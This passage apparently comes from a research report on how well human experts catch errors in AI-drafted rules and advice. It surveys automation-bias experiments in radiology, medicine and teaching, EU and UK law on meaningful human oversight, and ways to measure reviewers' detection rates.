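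Another error came from an unstated convention. Suppose that two sets each contain at least N^0.49 of the whole numbers from 1 to N. A mathematician asked whether adding a number from one set to a number from the other must produce a composite number at least once. The mathematician meant the question for large N, but the Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. If N is 1, both sets contain only the number 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer to the Lean version is "no". A specialist might fill in the condition that N is large without noticing that it is missing, but a prover does not add it.

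The risk also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, describes the risk as relatively low for these conjectures because the statements mostly need only integers and elementary operations. But both errors above also involve simple concepts.

### Faults that remain after review and testing

DeepMind's researchers also audited 100 statements from an early version of the repository, none of them open problems. At least 14 were unfaithful:

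| Effect of the fault | Statements |
|---|---|
| A slightly different problem, at least as hard | 7 |
| Impossible to prove | 4 |
| Weaker than intended | 3 |

These statements came from a collection that requires expert review, so 14% is a rough minimum for the error rate after review. The share of errors that reviewers caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many they had already removed. Half of the 100 were supporting statements, such as tests of definitions, so the error rate for research problems may be higher.

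Provers also missed some faults. AlphaProof attempted these 100 statements in ten runs at each of two levels of effort and refuted none of them, although four were impossible to prove. A statement that a prover has tried and failed to refute is more trustworthy than one that nobody has tried to refute, but it can still be wrong.

Even so, it helps considerably that people and provers examine a statement before anyone claims a proof. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, it used the repository's existing statement with only technical changes. The statement could still have misrepresented the problem, but nobody had adjusted it to suit the proof. The repository's maintainers also inspect the statement by hand whenever someone proves or refutes an open conjecture.

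Mathematicians have some idea of how hard an open problem should be, so a two-line proof makes them suspicious. Companies lack this warning sign because nobody expects a leave policy to be hard, and a wrong rule can go on producing confident answers unnoticed.

In both fields, testing is most likely to miss errors that cause no contradictions or strange results. Seven of the statements in DeepMind's audit had errors like this. They were reasonable problems, so neither a proof nor a failed attempt would have looked odd. In a company, the document might require 12 months' service while the rule requires only six. The rule would give the right answer for employees with three months or two years, so only a test involving somebody between six and 12 months would reveal the error. An expert could spot the wrong number immediately by comparing the rule with the sentence linked to it, so testing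 doesn't remove the need for experts to read the rules.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes a way to find such cases without relying on someone to think of them. A model drafts several versions of a rule, and a solver sorts them from strict to permissive. At each step towards a more permissive version, a second model judges whether the extra cases it allows would still meet the written requirement. If one draft required 12 months and another six, the extra cases would be employees who meet only the six-month requirement.

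The researchers tested this on 20 security requirements for AWS's cloud services, and experts judged the results. None of the rules chosen this way was unsafe, compared with five of the 20 chosen by taking the version that most drafts agreed on. On a further 152 requirements, a model flagged suspicious choices and the researchers confirmed that three were too weak. They did not inspect the rest, so there may be more. A policy's own expert, rather than a model, could answer the same questions, but if every draft required six months' service, the expert might never be asked about employees with nine months' service.

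## Doctors and other professionals given wrong machine advice

In experiments, doctors and teachers missed a large share of machine errors in their own fields, although very experienced radiologists did better than their juniors. Difficulty with notation could explain many of the failures described so far, because programmers can misread an assertion and most clinicians cannot read temporal logic at all. But a radiologist needs no formal language to judge an X-ray, so translating constraints into familiar terms may not be enough to make review work.

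### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) by how suspicious they look, using standard categories called BI-RADS. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers were simulating it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

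| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, all three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists could resist a wrong suggestion. The very experienced radiologists resisted best, but they still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

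The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists in the study never read mammograms without suggestions. The gaps of 37 to 60 points therefore combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For instance, if inexperienced readers would have graded 60% correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

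*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison. Nine radiologists read brain scans with and without an AI's marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks as unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% when they read the same scans without the marks. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because there were so few readers at each level and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were not immune.

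People also make omission errors, overlooking problems that the machine did not flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI missed some cancers. In those cases, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and the radiologists looked at the images less closely.

People may defer to any earlier opinion, not only a machine's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The AI's mistakes may have been more obvious, so this does not prove that people trust colleagues more. But it is evidence against attributing all of the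 deference to the advice coming from a machine.

Harm is rare if the system is accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists lost accuracy with AI in 32 observations, and in 12 of these they had adopted a wrong prediction. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the prediction was wrong. The overall rate is low more because the model was accurate than because the pathologists were vigilant.

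### Physicians advised by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

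| | Advice without inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 points. These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because they include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians who received some wrong advice did as well as the others on those three cases, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

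Physicians given flawed advice still did much better than radiologists given wrong categories. The physicians could use other medical resources and did not have to look at the advice. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The comparison is between flawed and sound advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have done without any.

The most recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong advice. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in everyone's advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging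 the ratings of three models from different companies.

The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested both cues together, so the general accuracy figure may have contributed nothing.

The cues may have helped by making physicians more careful or by telling them where the errors were. Either would be good for patients, but in the second case the other models, not the physicians, detect the errors. Planted errors are probably also easier for other models to catch than natural ones. When several models share a misconception, the cue will be green even though the advice is wrong.

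### Experts scoring teaching videos

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied how 12 people with teaching experience responded to an AI that scores teaching videos. The experts first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score.

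The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could make mistakes, but not that they had planted any. After excluding unsuitable cases, they analysed 26 planted errors.

| AI score | Share the experts disagreed with |
|---|---|
| Planted, 2 points off | 29% |
| Planted, 3 points off | 41% |
| Planted, 4 points off | 55% |
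| All planted errors | 44% |
| Correct scores | 10% |

Even when the AI's score was at the opposite end of the scale, the experts objected only slightly more than half the time. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts' blind scores agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha 0.38). An expert who would give a video a 3 may see nothing wrong with a 2 that should have been a 4. This probably lowers the detection rate, because the task is less clear-cut than checking whether a rule requires 6 or 12 months' service.

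The experts had teaching experience but did not know every subject in the videos. When a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI detected the mistake. The researchers had excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge to detect, so the 44% applies only to errors that a viewer could check against the video. A domain expert may do worse when reviewing a constraint on an unfamiliar part of the domain.

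Experts revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without changing their ratings, but an expert who has already given a score and thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change it. Of the 312 ratings made where the AI's score was a planted error, only about 11 (17% of the revisions) moved towards the wrong score and away from the reference score. Most of the errors that experts failed to flag therefore did not affect their own scores.

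People can judge a case correctly and still act on a machine's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists who saw wrong risk estimates. Of those who still put the mammogram in the right category, 19.4% changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the estimate.

### When a person and a model do better together

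Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. A positive g means the person and the AI together did better than whatever they were compared with.

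| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| With the person alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| … when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but the better of the two alone would usually have done better still. In one of the experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was the better of the two, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

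In decision tasks, people chose from fixed options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text. Accepting or rejecting a drafted constraint is a decision, while rewriting it is closer to creation. These results are only weak evidence that experts should edit drafts instead of voting on them. The gain for creation tasks is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, although it differed significantly from the result for decision tasks.

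*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to repeat the earlier analysis for generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever of the two did better alone, the pair did worse (−0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers' own checks were small. But the pattern matches the earlier one, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

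The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only weak evidence for having models draft and experts judge, because the analysis did not correct for the number of factors it examined, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Dividing the work also helps only if each side gets the part it does better. A domain expert may know far more than the model about which patients need an assessment but far less about whether a formula covers them.

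*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone, though the effects varied and the risk of bias was substantial. A 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. Making reviewers more suspicious of all advice could therefore reduce their accuracy.

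### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call this and similar interruptions "cognitive forcing". In the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these techniques reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective techniques frustrating or cumbersome.

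Forcing techniques do not always reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three such techniques failed to do so among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Answering before they saw the AI's advice did not fully protect doctors from its errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases.

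This rate is much higher than the video experts' 11 in 312, partly because it includes only cases in which the doctor was right at first. The doctors also had citations to persuade them, and people may have more reason to doubt themselves on a medical question with one right answer than on a matter of taste.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of consulting an AI. Of 70 American physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first. Both groups then received a summary of where the two analyses agreed and differed.

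| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 10.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Neither difference was significant, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When six people who had not followed the instructions were excluded, the group that decided first took about a minute and a half longer per case than the other group, a significant difference. The model alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly shows the disadvantages of deciding first when the advice is good.

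The study's procedure also had a flaw. Physicians who decided first had to enter their answers before the AI gave its own, so the AI had access to them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Anyone who wants an independent second opinion from a model should withhold the first opinion until the model has answered.

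### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This could explain why so many explanations fail. In a study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. A highlighted area shows which part of the image influenced the system's output, but the clinician still has to make the diagnosis to check it.

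Citations meant to make checking easier can also mislead. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, some doctors were right at first and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and causation may partly run the other way, since a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. Still, AWS's fidelity report could have the same effect if the sentence linked to a rule only seems to support it.

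The format of the advice can also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group worked alone, and the other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications.

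| Advice | Radiologists' gain over working alone | GPT-4's accuracy | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. This offers little support for their conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians notice errors. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, which must account for part of the benefit. Some benefit remained in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, so the reasoning may also have helped radiologists recognise right answers.

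The result for the list is more relevant to choosing among drafted constraints. When the first diagnosis was wrong, most radiologists gave it anyway, although in three of seven such cases the right one was further down the list. The comparison between formats is rough because GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each, and not always on the same cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other possibilities. Someone who picks the best of five drafted rules could fail to notice that a sixth is missing for the same reason.

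### Displayed confidence and training

RSNA, a society of radiologists, reports that Dratsch suggested showing how probable each AI output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The traffic-light ratings in Qazi and colleagues' trial did help, perhaps because they came from other models; a model's own confidence is least useful for detecting errors made with high confidence.

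Wrong advice misled physicians despite their 20-hour training course. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The experiments with experienced radiologists also do not show that a short course could teach what those radiologists had learned from years of practice.

### From diagnoses to constraints

Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals even when the material is familiar, so translating a constraint into plain English is unlikely to prevent this. Experience may help more than it did among the programmers who judged assertions, as long as it is experience with what the constraint describes. For example, a ward nurse might judge a rule about admissions better than a senior researcher who knows the literature on blood clots.

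The video experts each had their own score and tended to keep it, even when they missed an error. This habit would protect a project much less if it were selecting constraints, because someone who reviews a drafted rule usually has no version of their own, and a wrong rule goes into use unless they object. For constraints, the relevant figure is therefore the 44% of errors the video experts caught, not the 4% of ratings that moved the wrong way.

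Most of these experiments also included far more errors than a good drafting model would make. If one in 20 of 1,000 constraints were wrong, reviewers with the video experts' rates of detection and false alarms would object to 22 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. About four in five objections would be mistaken, and reviewers who repeatedly found their objections to be mistaken might stop objecting.

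Deciding first needs some adaptation, because a clinician who cannot write temporal logic cannot draft their own formula. They could instead list the situations that a rule must cover, or judge individual cases as in PICK, before seeing any draft. Such a list might include the people waiting in accident and emergency. None of these experiments tested whether experts who make such a list find more missing rules.

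Experts also have reason to spend more time on a constraint than on a single diagnosis, because a constraint applies to many patients or employees. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent 10 to 12 minutes on each case, but the AnIML experts spent well under a minute on each competency question.

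## What the law and its critics count as effective human oversight

From December 2027, European Union law will require human oversight of many AI systems, and it mentions automation bias. Under data-protection law, it already matters whether a person played a meaningful part in an automated decision. Neither law specifies how many errors an overseer must catch.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives its current rules on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

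| Required ability | What it could mean for someone reviewing drafted constraints |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | knowing that models often leave out part of a requirement |
| Remain aware of automation bias | remembering that a fluent draft can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | seeing that "only" does not mean "at least one" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | rejecting a draft, or withdrawing one already accepted |
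| Stop the system safely | taking a faulty rule out of use without breaking the rest |

The article prescribes a specific review procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

For other systems, the provider has to *enable* people to do what the table lists. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) interpret "effectively" as setting a minimum standard, but the legal article doesn't define the word, so they expect that courts will have to. They also find it odd that the list singles out automation bias, when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases matter too. Awareness of the bias is also a weak requirement, since physicians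 followed errors planted in ChatGPT's answers despite being trained to evaluate AI output.

Article 14 covers AI systems with certain uses in fields such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for the first group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for the second to 2 August 2028. As of late 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to either group.

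The delay was partly because the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Most of the drafting tools described so far would probably fall outside Article 14. A model that writes competency questions for a chemistry file format, for example, does not decide anything about workers or pupils. But a drafted rule could end up in a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. Approving the rule beforehand would probably not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use.

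### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation could evade this rule by having an employee click "approve" on everything. European guidelines therefore require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, notes in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

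The Dutch draft turns this into practical questions about whether reviewers can use relevant information that the algorithm lacks, could make the decision without the algorithm, have enough time, and can overrule it without fear of punishment. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect in February 2026 and made such decisions easier to use. But organisations that make them must provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention.

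In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), Britain's data-protection regulator proposes criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant facts behind the decision.

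These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Organisations don't yet apply the idea consistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

It is less clear how the test applies to a person who approves a rule instead of an individual decision. Suppose an HR expert accepts a drafted rule about parental leave, and software then applies it to every employee. The ICO's draft guidance suggests two answers. It treats some simple rules, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, as decisions that a human has already made and a machine carries out. But it also states that designing or building a system does not count as involvement in the decisions the system later makes.

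The comparison with payment cards is reasonable if the expert understood the leave rule and chose it, but it's hard to argue that a human set the rule if a model wrote it and the expert approved it without reading it. The draft guidance does not cover model-written rules, although their legal status could depend on how carefully someone reviewed them.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

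Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful. His argument against them has four steps:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms for important decisions on the condition that people oversee them.
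2. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms seem safe without making them safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to oversee the algorithm instead of those who chose it.

For the second step, Green cites studies of automation bias and evidence that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. He also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is the opposite of the premise that recognising a good constraint is easier than writing one.

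*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the third step. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show it to judges if it may not change any.

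His example of blame is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a faulty face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had made mistakes, but they had not chosen the system. Similarly, a company whose leave policy goes wrong could point out that an expert approved every rule.

Green wants to keep people involved, but he would first require a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to show that people can oversee it. Researchers would test whether laypeople, and then practitioners, can do so before the agency adopted the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm. Until an agency has such evidence, Green would presume that the oversight does not work.

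### How far the criticism applies to constraints

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues argue that nobody should dismiss oversight before defining what would make it effective.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to perform better than either would alone.

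These distinctions weaken Green's second step somewhat. Programmers rejected only about half of the incorrect assertions, but even that could prevent a lot of harm if rejecting some correct ones matters little. The evidence is a good reason not to rely on review alone, but it does not show that review is useless.

Green also limits his critique to people who judge individual outputs as an algorithm produces them. An expert usually reviews a constraint before it affects anyone, and can ask for counterexamples or return to it the next day. This is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people change a system to prevent future harm. But one wrongly accepted constraint can affect every later case.

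His proposal applies to constraints better than his critique does, because testing the reviewers would be fairly easy. Before a hospital relied on its clinicians to approve axioms, it could test them on a set containing known mistakes. Few of the projects described so far did anything like this.

Green also objects that effective oversight can make an unjust system look more legitimate. Better review would not answer this objection, because an expert can confirm that a rule matches a company's policy perfectly even if the policy treats people unfairly.

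### One hundred axioms by noon

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, each of them necessary and all four together sufficient. The overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A clinician with two hours to approve 100 drafted axioms has 72 seconds for each. At the average pace of the programmers who caught incorrect assertions, the clinician would need almost three and a half hours.

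**Causal power** means that the overseer's actions can change the outcome. The clinician has a reject button, but the engineers might restore rejected axioms that their software needs to run, which would make the button what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". The clinician also needs a way to add axioms, because the button only works on ones that have already been drafted. A team can test the button by checking whether a rejected axiom is absent from the finished ontology.

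**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The clinician has to understand what each axiom allows, what the guideline requires and what the software will do with the axiom. Their access varies between axioms, since someone who knows hospital admissions well may know little about drug interactions. The short deadline reduces it further by leaving no time to consult the guideline. An "I don't know" button would at least mean the clinician didn't have to guess.

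**Self-control** means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out, which requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Similarly, even a conscientious clinician may stop taking anything in by the eightieth axiom of the same form. Giving clinicians smaller batches would help more than telling them to concentrate.

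**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce risks while giving other interests their due weight. A clinician who also manages the project and has promised to deliver it by noon has a reason not to find problems. Reviewers with a vague doubt will also tend to accept if they must explain rejections in writing but not acceptances. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

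According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If the clinician could not understand the axioms in the time available, they are not morally responsible for the wrong ones, even if they signed the approval. This view is a good answer to the blame-shifting Green describes, although Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can work differently.

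The conditions are less useful for determining whether a review is good enough. They require "sufficient" knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague because different tasks need different amounts. Most people would have said that the programmers who judged assertions knew enough, but they were still unreliable. Checking a review against the four conditions can show why it is likely to fail, but finding out whether it works requires measuring its performance.

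### Signs that a review is only nominal

Organisations can easily record how many drafts reviewers approve, how many they override and how long each review takes. If reviewers can only accept or reject drafts, the override rate is just 100% minus the approval rate. It adds information only if reviewers can also edit drafts, postpone them or answer "I don't know".

Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. The trouble is that very different reviews can produce the same override rate. Here are three made-up reviews of 100 axioms:

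| | Wrong axioms in the batch | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, excellent reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Good drafts, random rejections | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 |
| Poor drafts, weak reviewer | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 30 |

IDEA2's 95.1% first-round acceptance rate is equally ambiguous. A minimum override rate would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting axioms at random.

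A low override rate can also result from fear. The Dutch draft describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used to profile job seekers. The handbook for staff stated that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely overruled the algorithm, but this was poor evidence that they agreed with it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation.

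Time per item is most informative when it is very short. Nobody can check an axiom against a long guideline in five seconds, so a reviewer who takes five seconds is either relying on memory or not checking. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may be confused or distracted. Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of 90 familiar axioms and five minutes on each of ten difficult ones averages 34.5 seconds, and may well be better than one who spends 34.5 seconds on every axiom. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise sees no ideal amount of time, because it depends on the decision.

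An organisation can measure detection directly by planting misleading data or outputs and checking whether reviewers notice, which the Dutch draft calls "mystery shopping". A team would also have to count the correct axioms that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The team would then need to remove the planted errors before the ontology goes into use.

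A small test can mislead. A reviewer who catches 74% of such errors has about a 5% chance of catching all ten in a set (0.74¹⁰), so a perfect score doesn't rule out missing a quarter of them in the long run. The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A team that plants obvious mistakes, such as an axiom that makes every patient a hospital, will learn little about whether reviewers notice "only" in place of "some".

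The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm, so it matters how an organisation explains the test. Using the results to improve batch sizes, deadlines and explanations seems less likely to discourage questioning than using them to rank staff.

Planted errors of this kind do not measure whether reviewers notice missing constraints. The Dutch draft suggests regularly giving reviewers some decisions to make without the algorithm. Having experts list the constraints they expect before they see any drafts would serve the same purpose. A team could also remove a necessary axiom from the batch and see whether anyone asks for it.

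## How much review improves the accepted constraints

A team can plant errors in drafts to estimate what share of wrong drafts its reviewers catch. The team also needs to know what share of the accepted constraints will be wrong, which depends as well on how many drafts were right before review and how many of those the reviewers accept.

### From 1,000 drafts to an accepted set

Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, a the share of correct drafts that reviewers accept, and d the detection rate. From 1,000 drafts, reviewers accept

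```
1,000 × p × a                correct ones
1,000 × (1 − p) × (1 − d)    wrong ones
```

The share of accepted constraints that are correct is therefore

```
p × a / ( p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − d) )
```

The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. With reviewers like these, 1,000 drafts would give:

| Drafts that are correct | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted set that is correct | Correct ones rejected |
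|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 370 | 255 | 59% | 130 |
| 90% | 665 | 51 | 93% | 235 |
| 99% | 732 | 5 | 99.3% | 258 |

The reviewers reject 26% of the correct drafts in every row, but they remove fewer wrong drafts as the share of wrong drafts falls. When half the drafts are wrong, they remove 245 wrong drafts and 130 correct ones. When 10% are wrong, they remove 49 wrong drafts and 235 correct ones, or almost five correct drafts for each wrong one. Review may still be worthwhile if a wrong constraint could hurt a patient, or if rejected drafts get a second look, as they do in IDEA2.

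The same result is simpler in terms of odds, the number of correct constraints for each wrong one:

```
odds after review = odds before review × a / (1 − d)
```

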